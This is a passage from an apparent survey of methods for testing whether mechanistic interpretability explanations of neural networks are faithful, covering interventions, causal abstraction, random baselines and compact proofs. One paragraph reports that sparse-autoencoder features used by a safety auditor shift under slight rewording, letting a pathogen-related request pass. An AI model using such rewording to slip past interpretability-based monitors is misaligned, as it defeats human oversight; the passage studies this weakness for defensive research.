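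Their most interesting proposal, "open-model surgery", combines conversation with direct inspection. Researchers would change a model's internals while talking to it, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. Because the researchers would have caused the effects they asked the model to explain, they could check its account against what they knew. For example, when Claude adds numbers, they could disable the route that works out the last digit and ask how it reached its next answer. If it still described carrying the one, that would be good evidence that its explanation did not depend on that part of the computation. If it reported that it had the rough size of the sum but was unsure of the last digit, they would have some reason to take its other reports about addition more seriously.

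## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can match a network's outputs without matching the internal steps that produce them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the first kind of match behavioural faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness. In their formal definition, an explanation supplies values s₁, s₂, … for the network's successive layers, and it is explanatorily faithful to the extent that these closely match the activations x₁, x₂, … that the network computes on a given range of inputs.

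Plausibility, or how convincing an explanation sounds, is independent of both properties. A child behind the van is a more convincing reason for the car to brake than a shadow, even if the car's network responded to the shadow. People can tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one if they have a record to compare it with, as the raters of Vineis and colleagues' narratives did. Without such a record, a high rating may show only that the explanation fits what people expect.

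### Whether a network contains an explanation

An explanation can be faithful only if the network has definite steps for it to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network does, and call the ideal account of those steps its ur-explanation. They adapt an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle unless the theories were at least roughly true. Networks also make accurate predictions about data they have never seen, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this would be just as miraculous if nothing inside the networks corresponded to regularities in the world.

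They then apply the argument to the researcher's own explanation. If it correctly predicts the activations at each layer and the effects of changing them, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it not to roughly describe the network's own steps.

The argument gives some reason to think that successful networks contain structure, but much less reason to think that each has a unique ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on sets of faulty rules of thumb. When the argument is applied to the researcher's explanation, its strength depends on how varied the predictions are. For example, "It goes for the coin" predicted the CoinRun agents' play well while the coin was in its usual place, but failed when the coin was elsewhere.

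Pragmatists object that an explanation is only a useful model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the tradition of William James and John Dewey, in which two theories are equivalent if they lead to the same predictions and interventions, whatever else they assume. On this view, engineers should judge an explanation of the hospital robot by whether it helps them predict failures or steer the robot. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) discusses this approach after finding that several incompatible explanations can pass the same causal tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that researchers may claim success on easy tasks and avoid harder questions about whether the explanation holds elsewhere.

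In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it, and they quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A pragmatist may need to know about the mechanism, for example to predict which sums the Pizza network will get wrong after losing some of its circles. The two sides disagree only about explanations that match on every prediction and every possible intervention, and both need tests to judge explanations that don't.

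### Comparing outputs

Suppose the proposed explanation is that the hospital robot takes the long corridor when its battery is low. The weakest test is to check, trip by trip, whether the robot takes the corridor this rule predicts. If it usually does, people can use the rule to predict similar trips, but they have learned nothing about how the network chooses a corridor. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make this point about LIME, which gives the same explanations for any two models with identical behaviour, even if their internal structures differ.

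A good fit can mislead even as a measure of behaviour. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) trained a small decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists had written parts of the Avila Bible, using ten measurements of the writing. They could read the tree's rules, so they knew which measurements had led it to name copyist 7 in one case. Given the original data, LIME ranked all of those measurements at the top. When the researchers replaced three randomly chosen measurements with a meaningless value, LIME made mistakes, especially about which measurements counted for copyist 7 and which counted against. Yet its reported fit to the tree's predictions rose from 0.13 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect. This is a single case, and both fits are poor, but it shows that the explanation with the higher score can be the worse one.

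Matching recorded outputs, however closely, cannot settle a claim such as "this component implements this step". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many claims about networks concern what would happen under an intervention, so researchers have to test them causally.

### Removing or keeping the named cause

Engineers can test whether the robot's choice depends on the supposed battery signal by removing that signal. On trips that start with a low battery, they could overwrite the signal with its average value over all trips and see whether the robot still takes the long corridor. If it usually takes the short one instead, the signal was necessary for the choice on those trips.

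Removal is one of three criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt from Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The other two are that a probe can read the property from the pattern, and that inserting the pattern into another run can make the network misrepresent the property.

Removal tests can produce both false positives and false negatives. Overwriting activations may change behavior simply by damaging the network, much as random vectors often diverted the Sokoban agent. The network may also have a backup for the removed signal. If the robot's network also counts its short trips, removing the battery signal might change nothing even though the robot normally relies on it.

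The opposite test keeps the named cause and disrupts everything else, to see whether that cause is sufficient. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, reports a test of this type on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Asiaee ran it on such sentences and on corrupted versions of them, then copied the activations of a few attention heads (components that move information between words) from the intact run into the corrupted one. The score was

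recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_intact − g_corrupted)

where g is how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" in each run. A score of 0 means that the copied activations restored none of the preference, and 1 means that they restored all of it. Scores outside this range count as 0 or 1. Restoring just three of the model's 144 heads gave an average recovery of 0.964, and restoring 13 gave 0.972.

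Restoring the activations of those three heads is therefore nearly enough to recover the answer, but this doesn't explain how the model found it. The heads are late in the network and copy a name to the output, so their activations already contain the results of earlier steps. In the same way, copying the model's final output would recover the answer perfectly without explaining how the model computed it.

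A cause can also be sufficient without being necessary. If either a low battery signal or a high trip count is enough to send the robot down the long corridor, removing one makes no difference when the other is present. Engineers who run only one of these tests can easily draw the wrong conclusion about which signal matters.

### Changing what the agent sees

Tests that overwrite activations can put a network into states it would never reach on its own. Engineers can avoid this by changing the robot's situation and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies. The change must affect only the factor they want to test. If they drain the battery by sending the robot on extra deliveries, they also raise its trip count, and either change could explain a switch to the long corridor. Researchers call an intervention that alters more than intended a fat-hand intervention. Draining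 the battery while the robot stands still would be a better test.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used changes like these to check claims about agents that play Atari games. Researchers often explain such agents with saliency maps, or heatmaps of the screen. One way to make them is to blur or mask a small region and measure how much the network's outputs change. Regions where this has the largest effect appear brightest, and people tend to assume the agent is attending to them.

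Atrey and colleagues first examined how researchers had used the maps, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour or of what it had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. They recommend stating each claim in three parts: which objects are bright on the map, what the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour results. They tested three claims in this form, using versions of the games in which they could move objects and change other details.

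The best-known claim concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the bricks to get the ball to the top rows. The tunnel was bright on the agent's heatmap, so the agent seemed to have learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel was dimmer in positions on the left and brighter in positions on the right. Moving the ball and paddle too didn't restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's location, which undermines the heatmap as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The experiment doesn't settle whether it does, because it compared heatmaps and didn't record where the agent sent the ball.

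The second claim came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright as the player's own character, so the agent might have been using the score to find its way round the board. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.
- They kept it fixed for the whole game.
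- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

Each of the four changes to the displayed score affected how many points the agent earned, usually because the agent died early, but hardly changed the score's brightness on the heatmap. The correlation between the change in points and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and was statistically significant for only one of the four changes. The heatmap correctly identified the score as something that affected play, but it did not show how the agent used the score or when changing it would do harm. Some of the harm may have come from showing the agent numbers it had never seen at that point in a game.

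The third claim was that enemies become brighter as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of play, only one of the five enemies showed a statistically significant tendency to brighten as it came closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and brightness. Another showed a weaker tendency in the opposite direction. When the researchers moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on brightness for any of them. Someone who watched a few striking moments could easily have mistaken them for a general pattern.

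Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their results show that a bright region needs further testing before anyone bases an explanation on it. They studied only two games, with agents trained by one method, so the results don't show that every heatmap is misleading.

Later work has found a similar problem in explanations that language models write. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) inserted a random word into a question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In one example, the model had to judge whether the horses pulling a carriage were scrawny. When the researchers added the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the model's answer probabilities shifted sharply, and it explained that joyous horses are not scrawny.

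An earlier version of this test counted an explanation as unfaithful if the inserted word changed the model's answer but the explanation left it out. A model could pass that test by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured the size of each shift as

shift = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the change. They then calculated the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the word. For the largest Llama 2 model they tested, the correlation was 0.41 on sentence pairs like the one about horses, but only 0.08 on a set of common-sense questions. By the earlier test, the common-sense explanations had looked more faithful, because they were long and mentioned nearly everything. Newer models may do better, but an explanation that includes every possible cause still won't help anyone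 identify the one that mattered.

(Siegel and colleagues call this property "explanatory" faithfulness, but their test compares only inputs, outputs and the written explanation, so it can't show that the explanation's steps match the network's.)

### Swapping values between runs

Engineers can test a claim about the network's steps by copying internal values from one run into another. Suppose they record the robot's activations on one trip that starts with a low battery and on another that starts with a full one. They rerun the full-battery trip, but just before the robot chooses a corridor, they replace the supposed battery signal with its value from the low-battery trip. They leave everything else, including the robot's sensor readings, the same. If the explanation is right, the robot should now take the long corridor.

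This is an interchange intervention. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the robot does what the explanation predicts. If the robot chooses the predicted corridor in 83 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 0.83.

Whether 0.83 is good depends on which swaps the engineers chose. If they only copied "low battery" into full-battery trips, any disturbance that pushes the robot towards the long corridor would score well. They should also copy "full battery" into low-battery trips and check that the robot switches to the short corridor. Swaps between trips with the same battery level check that nothing else changes, but they are easy to pass. Suppose 60 of the 100 swaps were of this type and all succeeded. Then only 23 (57.5%) of the 40 swaps that should have changed the robot's choice did so.

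The engineers should also examine the 17 failures. If most occurred when a door was shut, the robot probably responds to doors as well as to its battery, and the engineers can add this to the explanation. If the failures are scattered at random, the engineers may have copied only part of the signal.

A sample of 100 also leaves some uncertainty. If the engineers fix the number of swaps in advance and choose them at random, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.90. This interval isn't valid if they keep checking the score and stop when it looks good. Asiaee recommends intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. The simplest of these extends about 0.26 on either side of the estimate after 100 swaps. In Asiaee's experiments, methods that also account for how much the results vary needed roughly 10 to 30 times fewer runs to confirm the same claims.

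### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these swaps is causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues propose as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. It treats both the network and the explanation as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. The network has a huge number of variables, while the explanation of the robot has two: whether the battery is low and which corridor the robot takes.

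To connect them, researchers ignore the activations that have no counterpart in the explanation, group the remaining ones into variables, and merge values that the explanation doesn't distinguish, such as all charge levels that count as low. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the researchers allow,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Here L is the network and H is the explanation. The function τ translates the network's state into the explanation's terms, and ω does the same for the intervention i. For the robot, i copies a set of activations from a low-battery trip, and ω(i) sets "battery low" to yes. The left side of the equation is the result engineers get when they make the change in the network and then translate the outcome with τ. It must match the right side, which is the result the explanation implies when they make the corresponding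 change there.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. An obvious procedure is to check each pair and then compare the two results. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that one group of neurons records whether the first pair matches and another records whether the second does.

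Suppose the network first receives two triangles, then a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so it answers "false". In another run, it receives a square and a triangle, then two triangles. Only the second pair matches, so it again answers "false". Copying the first-pair signal from the second run into the first run makes the network answer "true", as if neither pair matched. The two-step procedure implies this result, whereas an explanation that only reproduced the network's ordinary answers would give no reason to expect it.

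An explanation that passes every allowed swap is an exact abstraction. Otherwise, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), it is approximate, and interchange-intervention accuracy measures how closely it matches the model. Geiger and colleagues point out that if both runs in a swap use the same input, this accuracy only measures how often the explanation and the model give the same output, so how much the test adds depends on the choice of runs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which runs to use.

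The choice of swaps can greatly change how faithful an explanation appears. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping only 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee then swapped values between images in both the original and simplified networks and compared their answers. The networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A reported accuracy therefore means little unless the researchers also state which values they swapped and how many at once.

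A high score on demanding swaps is strong evidence that the named signal plays the role the explanation gives it on the runs tested. The evidence is weaker if the swap creates a state that never occurs in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate dormant pathways that the network doesn't ordinarily use. The engineers could then steer the robot reliably with such a signal and wrongly conclude that the robot normally uses it. Combining swaps with real changes to the battery makes this mistake less likely.

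### How much a person can follow

A network is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself because it matches every output and every internal step. But Geiger and colleagues observe that a full list of its weights and activations doesn't give people any understanding of the principles behind its behaviour. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and each omission risks making some of its predictions wrong.

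Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose a measure of how much someone can leave out. They rank features by importance and find the smallest number k for which

average error when only the top k features are known < ε

The reader chooses the tolerance ε. Suppose the battery level alone predicts the robot's corridor on 95% of trips, and adding the state of the doors raises this to 99%. A nurse who wants to know when to expect a delivery can probably ignore the doors, but an engineer investigating a missing delivery can't. In Asiaee's test on GPT-2, going from three heads to 13 improved recovery by less than one percentage point, so the shorter list was nearly as good for restoring the answer.

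A short explanation can also be accurate about the cases it covers but too narrow. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compared methods that explain a digit-recognising network by showing a few typical examples of each digit. One method chose examples that the network nearly always classified as the intended digit, but its 4s all looked much alike. A viewer might conclude that the network relies on an open top and thin strokes. Another method's examples were less representative overall, but they would have prevented that mistake because they included a 4 with a closed top, which the network also accepted.

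Whether explanations help people predict agents is a separate question from whether they are faithful, and the evidence is mixed. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues studied 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Each person saw heatmaps, bars showing which kinds of reward the agent expected from each action, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues reported that summaries of important moments helped people understand agents better than summaries of random moments, but that adding heatmaps made no significant difference in most cases. Both studies measured understanding in several ways, and people who do well on those measures may still be unable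 to predict the agent's next action in a new situation.

Hase and Bansal tested prediction more directly in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), although they used classifiers, not agents. People tried to predict a model's outputs on new or altered inputs, with and without explanations from five methods. They found clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases. LIME helped with data in tables, and a method that showed similar examples helped people predict the effect of changing an input. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them. A team that chooses an explanation based on users' preferences may therefore discard the most helpful one.

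## Keeping an explanation from overfitting

An explanation overfits when it matches the cases people built it on through accidents that don't recur. Suppose the hospital's engineers have a log of ten of the robot's corridor choices. For each trip, the log also records 1,000 yes-or-no attributes that have nothing to do with the choice, such as whether a lift in another building was moving. If each attribute is a fair coin flip, any one of them matches all ten choices with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is

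1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62

So the engineers have a 62% chance of finding an attribute that fits every choice in the log but doesn't help predict the next one. With twenty choices in the log, the chance is only about 0.1%.

We can also count this in bits. Writing down ten choices takes 10 bits, one for each. Naming one attribute out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so "the corridor follows attribute 617" is about as long as the list of choices it replaces. With twenty choices, the explanation still takes about 10 bits but replaces 20, saving about 10. If the attributes are irrelevant, the chance of finding an explanation that saves k bits by luck is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about 0.1% for a saving of 10 bits.

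If the engineers accept an attribute that matches at least 18 of the 20 choices, they also have to list the exceptions, which takes almost 8 more bits. The saving falls to about 2 bits, and the chance of finding a match by luck rises to 18%. If they require a perfect match but also test rules based on whether two attributes agree, they have 499,500 pairs to choose from. Naming a pair takes about 19 bits, and the chance that some pair fits all 20 choices by luck is nearly 40%.

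### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, much as the engineers searched 1,000 attributes.

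*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from that experiment and collects similar results for neural networks. Heatmaps and sparse autoencoder features can both look sensible even after researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers. The paper also includes a small demonstration with BERT, an early language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. Even when BERT's weights were random, a probe could predict from its activations whether a sentence was positive or negative more accurately than guessing.

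A network with random weights still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which activations tend to go with praise. The probe can then predict a review's sentiment, but this isn't evidence that the network itself works out the sentiment.

A fairer test compares a trained network with random ones of the same design. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but they did not differ significantly from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly. Another model, Pythia-160M, did pass the test when probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of this information was already present in the model's input, but by the final layers, probes on the trained model did clearly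 better than probes on copies with randomised layers.

### What can go wrong, and how to measure it

The paper separates four failures that people often group together as "fragility":

- Estimation error comes from too little data or too many tests. The lucky attribute is an example, and samples as small as the airline agent's 50 runs are vulnerable to it.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation researchers allow fits badly. If the robot responds to both its battery and the doors, no explanation that mentions only one of them will fit well.
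- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The last failure is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when researchers show that a probe can read the battery level and then claim that the robot uses it.

To make these failures measurable, the paper treats every explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Surrogate policies are one example, and circuits and probes are others. Researchers have to make three choices. They choose a set E of explanations they will consider, a distribution μ of questions the explanation should answer, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The risk of an explanation e is then its average error:

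L(e) = average of D(a(q), aₑ(q)) over questions q drawn from μ

Here a(q) is the network's true answer to question q, and aₑ(q) is the explanation's answer. If μ picks one of the robot's trips at random and D is 0 for the right corridor and 1 for the wrong one, L is the share of trips the explanation gets wrong. If μ instead picks a random swap of internal values, L is one minus the interchange-intervention accuracy.

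The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. Identifiability depends on the questions and the allowed explanations as well as the network. More data of the same kind can reduce estimation error, but it can't distinguish two explanations that give the same answers to every question in μ.

### Two remedies

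When many models fit the same observations, researchers can restrict E. If the engineers had decided in advance to consider only ten attributes that could plausibly affect the robot, the chance of a lucky match on ten trips would have been about 1% instead of 62%. But they would also have ruled out every cause not on their list, so they should report the list as an assumption.

A restriction doesn't help when several causes are present and each is enough to produce the behaviour. We can adapt the paper's minimal example to the robot. Suppose the robot's network has two internal signals, A and B. Each turns on when the battery is low, and the robot takes the long corridor if either is on. The possible explanations are that the choice depends on A alone, on B alone, on both or on neither. To test an explanation, the engineers switch off every signal it leaves out and check whether the robot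 still behaves normally.

| Explanation | Wrong on ordinary trips | Full battery, A forced on | Full battery, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | predicts short (wrong) | predicts short (wrong) |
| A alone | 0% | predicts long (right) | predicts short (wrong) |
| B alone | 0% | predicts short (wrong) | predicts long (right) |
| A and B | 0% | predicts long (right) | predicts long (right) |

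Three explanations fit ordinary trips perfectly: A alone, B alone, and "A and B". Preferring the smallest explanation rules out the correct one, "A and B", and leaves a tie between the other two. No preference that treats the two signals alike can break the tie, because A and B play identical roles. Forcing one signal on while the battery is full separates the explanations, and only "A and B" gets both cases right. The remedy here is to add these interventions to μ.

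Asking fewer questions can't help engineers choose between explanations if at least one answers every question correctly. Any such explanation will also be perfect on a shorter list, and others may become perfect too. If no explanation is perfect, removing questions can produce a single winner, but the engineers learn nothing new about the robot. For example, suppose one explanation fails only when a door is shut, and another fails equally often but only at night. Dropping the questions about doors breaks the tie by giving the first explanation a perfect score.

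The engineers in the example knew which signals to force on. In a large network, the backup signal may be active only in some situations, and finding the intervention that reveals it is an unsolved problem.

### Counting the rivals

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted the rival explanations for trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

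They first tried every possible circuit within the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out the steps. They found 159 placements that passed every test of swapping internal values, including some for each procedure.

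As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as 0 or 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of competing explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each gate.

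These counts make the problem look worse than it is, because some of the rivals hardly differ. In a worked example from the paper's appendix, four of 56 possible formulas for XOR passed all the tests. One amounts to "at least one input is on, and not both", and another to "it is false that both are on or neither is". These two can use the same two neurons for the same two facts, and differ only in which state of each neuron they label 1. But each formula also passed with one of its steps in either of two neurons, and that difference matters to an engineer who wants to know which neuron to change.

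Language models are too large to search exhaustively, but researchers have found competing explanations in them too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. It is less clear how much such circuits differ in what they compute. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make when they search for a circuit, and found circuits that were not interchangeable.

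An explanation may also have fewer rivals when the model is confident in its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of chosen groups of neurons in three families of language models. It found that alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Researchers would still have to look for alternatives in the confident cases.

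### A procedure for testing an explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a set of checks. Together with held-out tests, they make a procedure that the hospital's engineers could follow:

1. Declare the question. Before looking at the results, write down which behaviour needs explaining, which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations are allowed and how to score errors.
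2. Hold out some cases and some conditions. Build the explanation without them, then test it on them once.
3. Run the same analysis on randomised networks, and check that the explanation of the trained network scores higher.
4. Report the uncertainty in the score, along with every rival explanation that passed the same tests.

Testing an explanation on held-out cases catches matches that were due to chance. An irrelevant attribute that fits the first ten trips has only a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting five held-out trips. This protection disappears if the engineers keep trying new attributes until one passes, because they are then searching for an attribute that fits all fifteen trips.

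Held-out conditions catch explanations that work only in familiar circumstances. In the earlier robot example, an idle weekend can separate battery level from trip count, while five more trips in an ordinary week can't. For a language model, swapping in a synonym can be enough of a change. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins that researchers use to read a model's activations. In its example, the strongest features on a sentence about growing a pathogen concerned laboratory culture. After a slight rewording, they concerned workplace culture, so a safety auditor relying on them would have let the request through.

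Ladner and Althoff measured how much the 20 strongest features changed under paraphrases chosen to disrupt them. Their score divides the number of features present both before and after the paraphrase by the number present at either time, so 1 means no change. Replacing one word with a synonym gave scores in the worst layer of 0.27 to 0.70 across nine combinations of model and stand-in. A full rewording gave 0.05 to 0.38. They emphasise drops of 73% and 95%, but these come from the worst combination, an autoencoder for GPT-2.

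Some of the change may be in the model itself. The model predicted a different next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful explanation ought to change when the computation does. A failure under a new condition therefore shows that the explanation doesn't cover that condition, but engineers still have to find out whether the explanation was wrong or the model did something different.

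For the comparison with randomised networks, let T be the score of the explanation on the trained network and B the number of randomised networks. Then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score T or higher) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the trained network must beat all 20 to reach it. Running many tests at once requires more networks. To check twelve layers with the simplest correction, which divides the threshold by twelve, the engineers would need at least 239.

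The comparison supports different conclusions depending on what researchers randomise. If they randomise every weight, a higher score for the trained network suggests that training mattered. If they randomise only the later layers, it suggests that those layers add something to what the earlier ones provide. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, so that "low battery" is assigned to arbitrary trips, or use a copy of the network from partway through training. With an agent, they should give every version the same recorded observations. A robot with random weights would soon get stuck against a wall, and its activations there would provide little information about deliveries.

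More than one explanation can beat random networks. In the two-signal example, "A alone" and "B alone" would both do so easily. If the engineers have no intervention that distinguishes the two explanations, they should report that either signal is enough and that the evidence doesn't favour one explanation over the other.

### Proofs that reward accuracy and brevity together

A held-out test measures how accurate an explanation is, but not how much it simplifies. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the qualities that should make people prefer one explanation to another. It separates accuracy on the data used to build an explanation from fruitfulness, which is success on data that wasn't available at the time. It also gives three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, its description length, and the length of the shortest program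 that could generate it.

They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would increase

log P(data | explanation) − complexity

With both terms in bits, this is the trade-off from the coin-flip example. An extra detail has to save more bits in describing the data than it takes to state. Their illustration, adapted from the physicist David Deutsch, is a Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits Hades. The myth would explain winter just as well with other gods. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, and it correctly predicts that the southern hemisphere has winter during the northern summer.

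Compact proofs test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. Researchers turn the explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation can lower this minimum but never raise it above the network's true accuracy. A good explanation gives a high minimum with little computation.

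Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how networks work to shorten proofs of how well they perform. They studied 151 small networks that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number they attend to. A proof that doesn't use this explanation can run the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs, while a proof that uses it can skip most of them. For example, if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied sequences made from the same numbers.

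| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | no explanation | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Simplified sequences | the network's division into three paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Shortest of the three | the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The middle proof lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points and needs about four million times less computation. The shortest proof lowers it much more because the explanation is only approximately true. The networks' attention also depends slightly on things other than the size of the numbers, and the proof has to assume the worst case for their effects. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

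Compact proofs can also help settle a dispute. Two teams had studied networks that are given two ways of shuffling five objects and must name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. One team concluded that the networks multiply matrices representing the shuffles, and the other that individual neurons respond to particular families of shuffles, known as cosets. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed and proposed an explanation that accounts for both sets of observations.

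Wu and colleagues then turned the coset explanation and their own into proofs for 100 networks. The coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and when Wu and colleagues examined these, they found that many didn't work as the explanation described. Without the proofs, they might have assumed that their explanation covered all 100.

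A guarantee of 0% isn't strong evidence that an explanation is false. The observations about cosets were correct, but they left too much unspecified for a proof, and a cleverer proof might have used them to reach a higher guarantee. A high guarantee is much more informative. In this case, favorable results from interventions were weak evidence. The group that proposed the coset explanation had supported it by changing values inside the network. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which they knew the explanation couldn't hold, and the results still appeared to support it.

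Proofs of this kind have so far worked only on small networks. When a network has many parts, small unexplained errors in each may largely cancel out in practice, but a proof must assume that they add up. Gross and colleagues found that this could make a guarantee worthless even when the actual errors were tiny. Ladner and Althoff have since used related methods to bound the errors of autoencoders inside language models, but only one layer at a time. They also retrained one autoencoder to cut its guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would survive when words were replaced with synonyms.

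### Whether simplicity, better methods or usefulness is enough

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival theories, which works well for ruling out explanations that fit by chance. As the coin-flip example shows, an explanation much shorter than the data it replaces is unlikely to fit by accident. Simplicity helps less when a network contains several sufficient causes. In the two-signal example, two explanations tie for simplest, and both are shorter than the true one. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't leave a single explanation in their networks. They ask whether anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

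Other researchers expect better methods to solve these problems, and there has been progress. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in vision models and prove that each one agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, which tests on individual images can't establish. The proof guards against a circuit that passes on the tested images but fails on slightly different ones. It doesn't by itself rule out a second circuit with the same guarantee. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many improvements, such as random baselines and limits on the power of probes, are statistical remedies introduced one method at a time. It seems better to apply them to every method than to wait for each one to show the same problem.

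Pragmatists would say that an explanation only has to be useful. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use both without having to decide which is true.

An explanation judged by its usefulness should still be compared with simpler alternatives. If the engineers want a low-battery warning, a probe on the robot's activations may provide one, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a probe on a random network would work as well. But they should compare the probe with reading the battery gauge.

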